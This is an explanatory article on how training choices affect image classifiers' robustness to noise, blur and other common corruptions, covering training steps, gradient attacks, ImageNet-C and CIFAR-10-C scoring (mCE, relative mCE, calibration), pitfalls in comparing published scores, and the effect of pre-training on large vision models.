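# How training choices affect image classifiers' robustness to noise, blur and other common corruptions

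## What image corruptions are and how a classifier is trained

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as dog breeds or road signs. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which process a picture through a long series of simple arithmetic operations. Training on labelled pictures sets the weights, the adjustable numbers in those operations. A common corruption is a change to a picture, such as noise, blur, fog or compression, that is not designed to fool a particular classifier. Corruptions usually reduce a classifier's accuracy, by an amount that depends partly on how its developers trained it.

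Dodge and Karam (2016) tested four networks in *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks* and found VGG-16 the most resilient. In one example, VGG-16 labelled a photograph of a Persian cat correctly, but its top label changed to "toy poodle" after a light blur and "chow-chow" after mild random noise. Compression and reduced contrast left the label unchanged. On 10,000 pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the networks' accuracy also fell quickly under blur and noise, while JPEG compression did little harm until the quality setting dropped below 10 out of 100. Under very heavy noise, average accuracy was below 20%, although people could still recognise the pictures easily. Inside VGG-16, blur caused a very small change in the output of the first layer, which grew into a large change by the last convolutional layer.

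Cameras, weather and file formats cause most of these corruptions. In low light, an image sensor adds random speckle. A lens focused at the wrong distance spreads each point of the scene into a small disk, and movement during the exposure smears it along a path. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) also lists snow, fog, frost on the lens, and the stray pixels that bit errors can cause. According to *Image Quality Assessment Guided Deep Neural Networks Training* (2017), denoising and compression can also blur a picture, and strong JPEG compression leaves blocky edges and ringing.

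Classic training sets contain few corrupted images. Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016), in *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, point out that ImageNet's photographs come from a photo-sharing site, where people tend to upload the best of several attempts. Test pictures usually come from the same source, so a high test score is weak evidence of how well a classifier will do on images from a moving robot's camera.

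### Average case and worst case

"Robust" has two common meanings, and a classifier can do well on one and badly on the other. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as an average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,(f(c(x))=y)\,\big]$$

Here $x$ is a picture, $y$ is its correct label, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of such pairs. The classifier $f$ outputs the label $f(x)$ for $x$. A corruption $c$ is a function that turns a clean picture into a damaged one, and $C$ is the set of corruptions, each weighted by how often it occurs in the real world. $\mathbb{P}$ is the probability of a correct label under one corruption, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages that probability over $C$. Without $c$, the probability is ordinary clean accuracy.

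The weights in $C$ can change a classifier's corruption robustness substantially. If a classifier labels 80% of foggy pictures and 40% of noisy ones correctly, its corruption robustness is 60% with equal weights, but 76% for a harbour camera that takes nine foggy pictures for every noisy one. Nobody knows the true frequencies in general, so benchmarks use a fixed list of corruptions instead.

Adversarial robustness replaces the average with a minimum, with $x$ and $y$ again drawn from $\mathcal{D}$:

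$$\min_{\delta\,:\,\|\delta\|_p<b}\ \mathbb{P}\big[\,f(x+\delta)=y\,\big]$$

The perturbation $\delta$ is a set of small numbers, one for each pixel value, and $\|\delta\|_p$ is its size. The subscript $p$ determines how size is measured. With $p=\infty$, it is the largest change to any single value, and with $p=2$, it is the Euclidean length. The budget $b$ keeps the change small, and the minimum selects the allowed perturbation that most reduces the classifier's accuracy. As written, the formula adds the same $\delta$ to every picture, but attacks normally compute a separate one for each picture, which can lower accuracy further but not raise it.

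### One training step

Training adjusts the network's weights slightly, many thousands of times. Each adjustment, or step, uses a batch of randomly chosen training pictures, and the number of pictures in the batch is the batch size. The training program may first alter these pictures at random, for instance by cropping or mirroring them. This is called augmentation, and it gives the network more varied pictures than the training set contains.

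The pictures then pass through the layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function, most often one that sets negative values to zero. Many networks also contain batch normalisation, which Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced to make training faster. For each unit it takes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the unit's values across the batch, and replaces each value $a$ with

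$$\gamma\,\frac{a-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta$$

where training sets $\gamma$ and $\beta$ along with the other weights. (A tiny constant, omitted here, prevents division by zero.) During training, then, the output for one picture depends on the other pictures in its batch. After training, the network uses fixed values of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ estimated from the training data. Those values describe the training pictures, whatever the camera later delivers.

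The last layer produces one score $z_k$ for each category $k$. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ is normally 1; a later section covers other values. With three categories and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The cross-entropy loss is $-\ln p_y$, the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives the correct category, so it is largest when the classifier is confidently wrong. In this example, the loss is 0.41 if the first category is correct and 2.41 if the third is.

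The next step is to compute the gradient, which is how fast the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. The calculation, called backpropagation, starts at the scores and works back layer by layer. When $\tau=1$, the derivative of the loss with respect to each score is that category's probability, minus one if the category is the correct one. In the example with the first category correct, the derivatives are −0.33, 0.24 and 0.09, so a step against the gradient raises the correct score and lowers the other two.

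The update moves the weights in that direction. Combining the formulas in Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017), in *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, gives

$$u_{t+1}=m\,u_t+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x\in B}\nabla_w\,\ell(x,w_t)+\lambda w_t,\qquad w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\,u_{t+1}$$

where $w_t$ stands for the weights at step $t$, $B$ for the batch, $n$ for the batch size and $\nabla_w\,\ell$ for the gradient of the loss. Three settings control the move:

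- The learning rate $\eta$ scales the whole step.
- Momentum $m$ carries over part of the previous step. At $m=0.9$, a gradient that keeps pointing the same way eventually moves the weights ten times as far per step as it would alone.
- Weight decay $\lambda$ pulls every weight a little towards zero.

Training settings vary a good deal between studies. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained from random starting weights for 100 epochs, or passes through the training set. They used batches of 64, momentum of 0.997 and a learning rate of 0.025, which they cut tenfold at four points. Vasiljevic and colleagues instead fine-tuned, or continued training, an already trained network. They needed only three epochs, with batches of 128, momentum of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.001 that dropped to 0.0001 for the last epoch.

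### How a gradient attack finds its perturbation

An attacker can turn the same machinery on the picture. The weights stay fixed, and backpropagation runs one stage further, to the pixels, which shows how the loss would change if each pixel value moved slightly. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, then takes a single step that raises the loss:

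$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(x,w)\big)$$

Every pixel value goes up or down by the same small amount $\varepsilon$, in whichever direction makes the classifier do worse. Goodfellow and colleagues explain the damage by how nearly linear networks are. Changing one value this little has no noticeable effect, but a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, and the effects of all the changes on the network's output add up. With random noise, they mostly cancel out.

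Their control experiment shows that the average case can be a poor guide to the worst case. A network with no special training mislabelled 89.4% of FGSM pictures of handwritten digits. Training with random noise of the same maximum size left that error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the form of the noise, whereas training on FGSM pictures cut it to 17.9%.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start from a random point within the budget and apply

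$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x\,\ell(x^t,w))\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is a small step size, $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations, and the projection $\Pi$ moves the result back to the nearest allowed picture whenever a step has gone too far. Because the attack recomputes the gradient after each step, it can follow a curved loss that a single FGSM step would misjudge. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures and found that the final losses clustered tightly. That suggests, without proving it, that other gradient-based attacks would not find much worse perturbations. They also write the training goal so that each picture has its own worst case:

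$$\min_w\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}\,\ell(x+\delta,w)\Big]$$

Training towards this goal is adversarial training, whose effect on common corruptions is the matter of a later section.

### Early comparisons with people

By 2016 networks could match people at recognising clean photographs. In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017) showed volunteers clean and noisy pictures from 16 everyday categories for a fifth of a second each, and gave three networks the same task. Moderate noise cut VGG-16's accuracy from 89.91% to 44.02%, and that of AlexNet, an older network, from 70.00% to 19.29%. The volunteers' accuracy fell only from 80.50% to 75.13%, so the noisy pictures evidently still contained enough information for recognition, which the networks failed to use.

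The obvious remedy was to add damaged pictures to the training set. Dodge and Karam (2017) tried this in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, fine-tuning separate networks on blurred and noisy pictures of ten dog breeds. The networks improved but still did much worse than the 15 people in the study. The comparison somewhat favored the people, who had no strict time limit and could look at example pictures while answering. The training set also held only 250 pictures. For the 2018 paper, the Geirhos group trained networks from scratch on a far larger set of distorted pictures, and each network beat people by a wide margin on the distortion it had trained on.

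Carrying that skill over to other distortions was harder. Vasiljevic and colleagues measured this for blur by fine-tuning VGG-16 on different mixtures. The figures below are top-5 accuracy, the share of pictures for which the right category is among the network's five most probable.

| Test pictures | No fine-tuning | Sharp + defocus blur (four strengths) | Sharp + camera shake | Strong defocus blur only |
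|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 90.88% | 90.59% | 90.56% | 16.10% |
| Strong defocus blur | 60.97% | 87.01% | 82.36% | 88.43% |
| Camera shake | 69.02% | 80.78% | 88.84% | 60.52% |
| Horizontal motion blur | 83.32% | 80.66% | 88.52% | 28.02% |

In this study, fine-tuning on one type of blur sometimes helped with others, although Hendrycks and Dietterich later summarised it as showing that such training is not enough to generalise to other types. Training on defocus blur recovered more than half of the accuracy lost to camera shake. Training on camera shake helped with all three kinds of blur but lowered accuracy on sharp pictures by about a third of a point. Defocus training slightly lowered accuracy on motion blur, probably because defocus removes fine detail in all directions and motion only along one. Leaving sharp pictures out of the training mixture severely reduced accuracy.

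The benefit of training on one type of noise barely carried over to another. In the 2018 experiments, Geirhos and colleagues trained one network on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, and tested it on uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount. The two look much alike to people, but the network's accuracy on uniform noise was close to the 6.25% expected from guessing. Even networks trained on every distortion except one of these two noises reached only 11% to 14% on the missing one, compared with more than 70% for a network trained on that noise directly.

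People have now mostly lost their lead over models in these studies. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that the huge image collections used to train current models already contain blur, noise and compression artefacts, so a good score on these corruptions no longer demonstrates generalisation. They built six deliberately artificial distortions, such as mosaics made of other pictures, and tested 19 people in a laboratory. The best models matched or beat the best people. People may still be ahead on strong blur. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) reanalysed existing human results and found that people often outperformed models on strongly blurred pictures, although models typically did better on undistorted ones. People also tended to fail on the same pictures as one another, to a degree that no model's failures matched.

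## Scoring a classifier on corrupted images

Early studies each corrupted images in their own way, so researchers couldn't compare scores across studies. Since 2019, they have usually solved this problem with a shared test set. Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C by applying 15 types of corruption at five severities to ImageNet's validation images, producing 75 corrupted copies of each image. A fixed list also makes it harder for researchers to test only the corruptions their own method handles well.

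### What the benchmarks contain

The 15 types come in four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital. Software generates them all and varies the effect where possible. For example, each picture gets its own fog cloud. Severity runs from 1, where some corruptions are hardly noticeable, to 5, where some nearly wipe out the picture. The last column below gives the error rate of AlexNet, the benchmark's usual reference model, for each type on ImageNet pictures, averaged over the five severities. AlexNet mislabels 43.5% of clean pictures.

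| Group | Type | What it imitates | AlexNet's error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise | Sensor noise in low light | 88.6 |
| Noise | Shot noise | Random variation in how much light arrives | 89.4 |
| Noise | Impulse noise | Stray coloured pixels from bit errors | 92.3 |
| Blur | Defocus blur | A lens out of focus | 82.0 |
| Blur | Glass blur | A view through frosted glass | 82.6 |
| Blur | Motion blur | A camera moving quickly | 78.6 |
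| Blur | Zoom blur | A camera rushing towards the object | 79.8 |
| Weather | Snow | Falling snow that hides parts of the scene | 86.7 |
| Weather | Frost | Ice crystals on a lens or window | 82.7 |
| Weather | Fog | Fog that shrouds the object | 81.9 |
| Weather | Brightness | Changing daylight | 56.5 |
| Digital | Contrast | Differences in lighting and in the object's colour | 85.3 |
| Digital | Elastic transformation | Stretching or squeezing of small regions | 64.6 |
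| Digital | Pixelation | Enlargement of a low-resolution picture | 71.8 |
| Digital | JPEG compression | Artefacts of a lossy file format | 60.7 |
| Validation | Speckle noise | Noise that grows with a pixel's brightness | 84.5 |
| Validation | Gaussian blur | Averaging of each pixel with its neighbours | 78.7 |
| Validation | Spatter | Rain or mud on the lens | 71.8 |
| Validation | Saturation | Editing that makes colours stronger or weaker | 65.8 |

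The four validation types, one for each group, are for tuning, such as choosing between two learning rates. Tuning on the 15 test types would raise the final score without making the classifier any better at handling new corruptions.

For the same reason, the classifier should not be trained on the test corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich allow cropping, mirroring and distortions outside the list, such as uniform noise, and they ask anyone who does train on the test corruptions to say so clearly. They want the score to measure how well a classifier handles corruptions it has not seen in training, much as people handle a new photo filter. As in the earlier noise experiments, training on a corruption mostly helps with that same corruption. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), copies of ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, became robust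 to the ImageNet-C corruptions they were trained on, but only occasionally to others. A network trained on every corruption in the list could therefore have a good average score and still fail on corruptions outside it.

Experiments on smaller datasets take less computation. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C use the 10,000 test images from each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 10 and 100 categories respectively. These images are 32 by 32 pixels. Tiny ImageNet-C has 200 categories and images of 64 by 64 pixels. In each CIFAR-10-C file, the first 10,000 images have severity 1 and the last 10,000 have severity 5 (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019, *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P*), so a script that reads only the start of a file will test the classifier only on the mildest corruption.

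Results on the small images in CIFAR-10-C may not carry over to larger ones. A draft of the benchmark paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), warned that scores on 32-by-32 images do not predict robustness on larger images. The 2019 version nevertheless includes CIFAR-10-C, which has become a standard test.

### From error rates to a score

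An evaluation takes a trained classifier, leaves its weights alone and goes through four steps:

1. Measure the error rate on clean test pictures, $E_{\text{clean}}$. Only the classifier's top answer counts.
2. Measure the error rate $E_{s,c}$ for each corruption type $c$ at each severity $s$. With 15 types, that makes 75 numbers.
3. Average the five severities within each type.
4. Average over the types, either directly or after dividing each type's error by a reference model's error.

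Some methods re-estimate the batch normalisation statistics from the corrupted images. This adapts the classifier to the test data, so their scores belong in a separate comparison.

With all error rates in per cent, corruption accuracy is

$$A_{\text{corr}}=100-\frac{1}{5\,|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}$$

where $C$ is now the benchmark's list of types and $|C|$ is their number. Every type and severity has the same weight. The corruption gap is clean accuracy minus this figure, or $(100-E_{\text{clean}})-A_{\text{corr}}$.

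Corruption error (CE) compares a classifier $f$ with a reference model on one type of corruption, and mean corruption error (mCE) averages the results:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f=100\cdot\frac{\sum_s E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_s E^{\text{ref}}_{s,c}},\qquad \mathrm{mCE}^f=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\mathrm{CE}_c^f$$

The sums over $s$ cover the five severities. The reference model, AlexNet, scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by AlexNet's error because some corruptions are harder than others, and the hard ones would otherwise dominate the average. The division also makes an improvement count for more on corruptions where AlexNet's error is lower. Cutting the error on brightness by one percentage point lowers that type's CE by 1.77, because AlexNet's error there is 56.5%. The same cut on impulse noise lowers CE by only 1.08.

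Relative mCE applies the same idea to the accuracy that a classifier loses. For each type,

$$\mathrm{Relative\ CE}_c^f=100\cdot\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E_{s,c}^{f}-E_{\text{clean}}^{f}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E_{s,c}^{\text{ref}}-E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{ref}}\big)}$$

and relative mCE is the average over the types. Take ResNet-50 under Gaussian noise. Its average error is about 70.9%, against AlexNet's 88.6%, so its CE is 80. Its clean error is 23.9%, so noise adds 47.0 points, while AlexNet's error rises by 45.1. The relative CE is therefore 104.

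Code that implements the formula needs the inner brackets. Hendrycks and Dietterich's paper omits them, and a literal reading would subtract the clean error once instead of five times, giving about 83 in this example. Their published figure is 104, which fits the bracketed version in *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023).

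### When accuracy and the gap disagree

Suppose that two invented CIFAR-10 models have these accuracies, in per cent, averaged over the 15 types at each severity:

| Model | Clean | Sev. 1 | Sev. 2 | Sev. 3 | Sev. 4 | Sev. 5 | Corruption accuracy | Corruption gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 90 | 84 | 77 | 68 | 56 | 75 | 20 |
| B | 86 | 83 | 79 | 74 | 67 | 57 | 72 | 14 |

Model A has higher corruption accuracy, but model B has a smaller gap between clean and corruption accuracy. A is normally the better choice for someone who needs correct labels, because it is more accurate everywhere except at severity 5. B's gap is smaller because its clean accuracy is nine points lower than A's, while its corruption accuracy is only three points lower. A classifier that labels every image "cat" would have a gap of zero, because its accuracy would be 10% on both clean and corrupted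 images.

Corruption accuracy and the gap between clean and corruption accuracy can also rank real models differently. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) introduced a public collection of tested models, which ranks CIFAR-10-C entries by corruption accuracy and lists clean accuracy beside it. In one version of the list, the fourth-place model had 96.66% clean and 90.94% corruption accuracy, a gap of 5.7 points, and the fifth-place model had 95.09% and 90.15%, a gap of 4.9 points. Ranking by gap would reverse their order.

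The gap between clean and corruption accuracy is more useful when two models have nearly the same clean accuracy. *ODF-Net* (Patel, Kaphle and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that has a separate pathway for edges and trains only on clean pictures. On CIFAR-10, the network's smaller version reached 86.44% clean accuracy and 75.97% corruption accuracy, compared with 86.31% and 70.16% for an ordinary ResNet-18. Its gap was therefore 10.5 points, against 16.2 for the ResNet-18, and better recognition of clean pictures cannot explain that difference.

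*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* defines two measures that a training change can improve. Relative robustness is the gain in accuracy on corrupted images over the baseline model. Effective robustness is how far a model's accuracy on those images exceeds the accuracy predicted from its clean accuracy, using a line fitted to ordinary models. A change can improve effective robustness and still cause the model to mislabel more images. For example, suppose the baseline falls on the line, and a training change lowers clean accuracy to 86%, where the line predicts 65% accuracy on corrupted images. If the new model scores above 65% on those images but below the baseline, its effective robustness is higher even though it makes more errors on them.

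### From AlexNet to ResNet-50

Hendrycks and Dietterich asked whether several years of better networks had also made classifiers more robust. Their answer depended on the measure:

| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 25.8 | 81.6 | 111.1 |
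| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |

All the later networks beat AlexNet on mCE, but none does on relative mCE. ResNet-50 makes about a quarter fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted images, but its accuracy drops slightly more than AlexNet's between clean and corrupted images. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that mCE had fallen mostly because the networks were more accurate in general, and that robustness itself had barely changed.

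ResNet-50 classifies about 39% of corrupted images correctly, compared with 21% for AlexNet. The ResNet-50 figure comes from multiplying its published corruption errors by AlexNet's error rates. Accuracy is lower on corrupted images than on clean ones by about 37 points for ResNet-50 and 35 points for AlexNet.

ResNet-50's relative mCE of 105.0 overstates how clearly it does worse than AlexNet. Its worst relative errors are 146 for elastic transformation and 132 for JPEG compression. AlexNet loses only 21 and 17 points on these types, so a difference of a few points produces a large ratio. Without these two types, ResNet-50's relative mCE would be 99.8, almost the same as AlexNet's 100. AlexNet also has less accuracy to lose, since it labels only 56.5% of clean pictures correctly. ResNet-50 keeps about 51% of its clean accuracy under corruption and AlexNet about 37%, which is a real improvement.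 Some larger and newer networks also did better than AlexNet on relative mCE, as the next section describes.

### Why published scores are hard to compare

Two papers can report scores on the same benchmark but average over different corruption types. ImageNet-C scores normally cover the 15 test types, but the CIFAR versions come with all 19, and Wang and colleagues list them as 19-type sets. The four extra types are slightly easier on average. On ImageNet pictures, AlexNet's average error is 78.9% over 15 types and 78.1% over 19. This difference is small, but the gap between fourth and fifth place on the RobustBench list is also small. Researchers who include the extra types in their final score also cannot use them for tuning.

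Sometimes it is unclear which corruption types a score covers. Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026), in *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, report testing 19 types but name only 15. Two averages over 15 types may also include different types. The CIFAR-10-C average in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) includes speckle noise and Gaussian blur, which are validation types, and omits Gaussian noise and frost. It was reasonable to omit Gaussian noise because some of the models had trained on it, but the average is not the standard score.

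Group averages have a similar problem because papers group the corruptions differently. Hendrycks and Dietterich classify brightness as a weather corruption, whereas Wang and colleagues classify it as digital. The ordinary ResNet-18 in the ODF-Net experiments averages 75.9% accuracy on the weather corruptions in CIFAR-10-C if brightness is included and 73.2% if it is not.

The choice of severities can make a larger difference. Testing only severity 3 saves four fifths of the work, but it gives nearly the same answer as the full test for only some corruptions. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* gives accuracies at each severity for Inception v3, another ImageNet network. Under fog, the network reached 59.5% at severity 3 and averaged 59.9% over all five severities. Under reduced contrast, it reached 53.9% at severity 3 but averaged only 45.2%, because accuracy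 fell to 9.7% at severity 5.

Some studies have good reasons for testing only part of ImageNet-C. *SwordBench* (2026), which is about steering the internal representations of image models, leaves out severity 5 because the corruption often hides the object. Its main tests use only Gaussian and shot noise. These choices may suit its purpose, but its results cannot substitute for a full ImageNet-C score.

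The name "mCE" is used for average error on corrupted images both with and without division by AlexNet's error. Patel and colleagues use the undivided version, 100 minus corruption accuracy, which gives 24.03 for the smaller ODF-Net and 29.84 for its baseline. They warn in a footnote that these values are not comparable with the divided version. On ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 has a divided mCE of 76.7 and an undivided average error of about 61. The third-best entry on Hendrycks and Dietterich's list of methods for improving ResNet-50 has a divided mCE of 63, so a reader who confused the two scales would rank an ordinary ResNet-50 ahead of it.

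Both scales are valid. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any model can serve as the reference, even one with 100% error everywhere, which gives the undivided average. But the published AlexNet errors are for ImageNet-C, so a CIFAR-10 study must choose another reference or report undivided errors. If it uses a reference without naming the model, other researchers can make little use of the score.

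The baseline can vary too, even when two papers use the same architecture. Hendrycks and Dietterich give ResNet-50 an mCE of 76.7, but they note that another group's ResNet-50 scored 80.6. That group's method, Patch Uniform, reached 74.3, which is 6.3 points better than the group's own baseline but only 2.4 points better than the baseline in the shared list. Variation between seeds adds further uncertainty, which a later section covers.

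Small choices in the test code also affect scores. The ImageNet-C pictures already measure 224 by 224 pixels, but RobustBench's code used to enlarge them and then crop them back to that size. When Croce and colleagues removed this step in May 2022, the top two models changed places. Using fewer test pictures makes a score less precise. For a model with 75% accuracy, the standard error from the choice of pictures is about 1.4 percentage points with 1,000 pictures and 0.4 with 10,000.

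### Stored JPEGs or corruption in memory

The file format can matter more than any of these choices. ImageNet-C consists of lightly compressed JPEG files, so a picture with Gaussian noise also has some JPEG damage. Researchers can avoid this by running the corruption code themselves and passing the result straight to the classifier, without saving a file. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* compares the two methods for an ordinary Inception v3 and for one that trained with Gaussian noise. The figures are accuracies in per cent:

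| Test pictures | Ordinary, in memory | Noise-trained, in memory | Ordinary, stored JPEG | Noise-trained, stored JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, all severities | 40.3 | 67.5 | 36.6 | 40.3 |
| Contrast, severity 1 | 68.2 | 66.5 | 62.5 | 63.9 |
| Contrast, severity 5 | 9.7 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| Fog, severity 1 | 67.3 | 65.1 | 61.3 | 62.9 |
| Fog, severity 5 | 51.0 | 39.6 | 42.9 | 40.3 |

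Training with noise seems to add 27 points of accuracy on Gaussian noise when images are tested in memory, but it adds less than four on the stored files. The gap is largest at severity 5, where the noise-trained network gets 57% right in memory and 10% on the JPEGs. In one example, it labelled a noisy picture "space shuttle" with 99% confidence in memory and "submarine" with 52% confidence after compression, although people can hardly see the difference. A likely reason is that JPEG compression rounds off fine detail block by block, so the stored noise no longer has the pattern the network learned to ignore.

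Which model scores higher can depend on the image format. On mild fog and mild contrast loss, the ordinary network scores higher on images held in memory, but the noise-trained network scores higher on the stored files. At severity 5, the ordinary network scores higher in both formats.

Hendrycks and Dietterich strongly prefer the stored files, because everyone then tests on the same images. The stored files are the right choice for comparison with published scores, but corrupting images in memory probably better imitates the input to a system that reads uncompressed images directly from a sensor. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* reports both versions separately for most corruption types, which avoids the problem but takes more computing. The problem does not arise with CIFAR-10-C, because its files store the pixel values without further compression.

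### Stability and confidence

ImageNet-P, CIFAR-10-P and the other "-P" sets test whether a classifier keeps giving the same answer while a picture changes slightly. Each ImageNet-P sequence has more than 30 frames, in which the picture may, for example, slide sideways by one pixel at a time. The flip probability is the share of frames whose top label differs from that of the frame before. For noise, each frame is compared with the clean first frame instead. Dividing the flip probability by AlexNet's and averaging over the ten kinds of change gives the mean flip rate, which is 58.0% for ResNet-50. A low rate does not mean the labels are correct, since a classifier that always answers "cat" never flips. Mitra and colleagues found a less obvious case in a pair of networks, where a small network passes pictures it is unsure about to a larger one. On CIFAR-10-P, the pair's accuracy fell from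 92.2% to between 80% and 85%, yet its answers flipped less often, because the small network passed on fewer pictures.

The networks' confidence therefore needs a measure of its own. Expected calibration error, which Wang and colleagues include in their survey, sorts the test pictures into bins by the probability that the classifier gives its top answer:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

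Here $B_m$ is the set of pictures in bin $m$, $M$ is the number of bins and $n$ is the total number of pictures. The formula compares each bin's accuracy with its average confidence. If a classifier is 90% confident about a bin of foggy pictures and gets 60% of them right, that bin contributes an error of 30 points, weighted by its share of the pictures. Corruption accuracy counts the wrong labels but ignores the misplaced confidence, which matters when another part of a system uses that confidence, as in the pair of networks above. Under mild noise on CIFAR-10-C, the larger network was right 84% of the time and the small one 67%, but Mitra and colleagues estimate that poor decisions about which pictures to pass on lowered the pair's accuracy by about 19 points.

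### What a report must state

A reader can use a corruption score only if the report gives the following information:

- The dataset and its version, the image size, and any resizing or cropping before the test. The version matters because Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), for instance, have issued a newer release of *Tiny ImageNet-C and Tiny ImageNet-P* since May 2019.
- Whether the corrupted pictures came from the stored files or from code running in memory.
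- The names of the corruption types, the severities and the number of pictures for each.
- Clean accuracy and corruption accuracy, with a separate result for each type. An average can hide losses: the larger ODF-Net gained 5.8 points overall on CIFAR-10-C but lost 8.5 on fog.
- The formula behind any figure called mCE, including the reference model and its error rates.
- The score of a baseline that the same researchers trained and tested in the same way.
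- All training data and augmentations, including any earlier training on web images, and whether they contain the test corruptions or close relatives of them.
- The pictures used to choose the training settings.
- Whether the classifier adapted to the corrupted pictures during the test.
- The number of training runs and the spread of their results.

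## Choosing the starting weights, architecture and model size

Training can start from random weights or from the weights of a pre-trained network, one that has already trained on a larger collection of images. The developer then either fine-tunes the whole pre-trained network on the images of interest or freezes it and trains only a new last layer, called a linear probe.

### Pre-training

The clearest test of pre-training keeps the architecture fixed and changes only the data. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, 2020) compared two copies of ResNeXt-101, a 101-layer relative of ResNet. The copy trained only on ImageNet's 1.2 million pictures had an mCE of 66.6 on ImageNet-C. The copy trained first on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures and then on ImageNet had an mCE of 51.7. The difference corresponds to about 12 percentage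 points of accuracy on corrupted images, but the second copy needed nearly 3,000 times as many pictures.

More recent models score far better. *DINOv3* (2025) gives results for nine large models, including DINOv3 itself. All are vision transformers, which cut a picture into square patches and compute how the patches relate to one another. The parameter counts below are approximate.

| Model | Learned from | Parameters (billions) | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE on ImageNet-C |
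|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 7 | 88.4 | 19.6 |
| PEcore | Images with text | 2 | 89.3 | 22.7 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 1 | 87.3 | 24.1 |
| AM-RADIOv2.5 | Imitating other models | 1 | 88.0 | 27.1 |
| AIMv2 | Images with text | 3 | 87.9 | 29.5 |
| SigLIP 2 | Images with text | 1 | 89.1 | 30.0 |
| Web-DINO | Images alone | 7 | 85.9 | 31.2 |
| EVA-CLIP | Images with text | 18 | 87.9 | 33.0 |
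| Franca | Images alone | 1 | 84.8 | 40.0 |

The researchers froze each network and trained a linear probe on ImageNet for 10 epochs, with a batch size of 1,024 and momentum of 0.9. They tried 30 combinations of learning rate and weight decay and kept the one that did best on ImageNet's validation images. ImageNet-C consists of corrupted versions of those same images, but choosing among 30 settings is unlikely to have raised the scores much. Image size is a bigger obstacle to comparison with older results, because the networks received images of 448 or 512 pixels a side, whereas ImageNet-C's stored files are 224 by 224 and would need enlarging first.

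If the scores are normalized by AlexNet's errors, as is standard, DINOv3's mCE of 19.6 means it mislabels about 15.5% of corrupted images. It mislabels 11.6% of clean images, so its corruption gap is about four points, compared with 37 for ResNet-50.

Neither size nor clean accuracy predicts how the models rank in the table. Web-DINO and DINOv3 have about the same number of parameters but score 31.2 and 19.6. EVA-CLIP, by far the largest model, ranks second to last. SigLIP 2 beats DINOv2 on clean pictures but has a clearly worse mCE. Learning from text does not explain the ranking either, since the best and worst models both learned from images alone. That leaves the training pictures and the training method, whose effects cannot be separated using these results. Anyone choosing starting weights should therefore look up or measure the particular model's corruption score.

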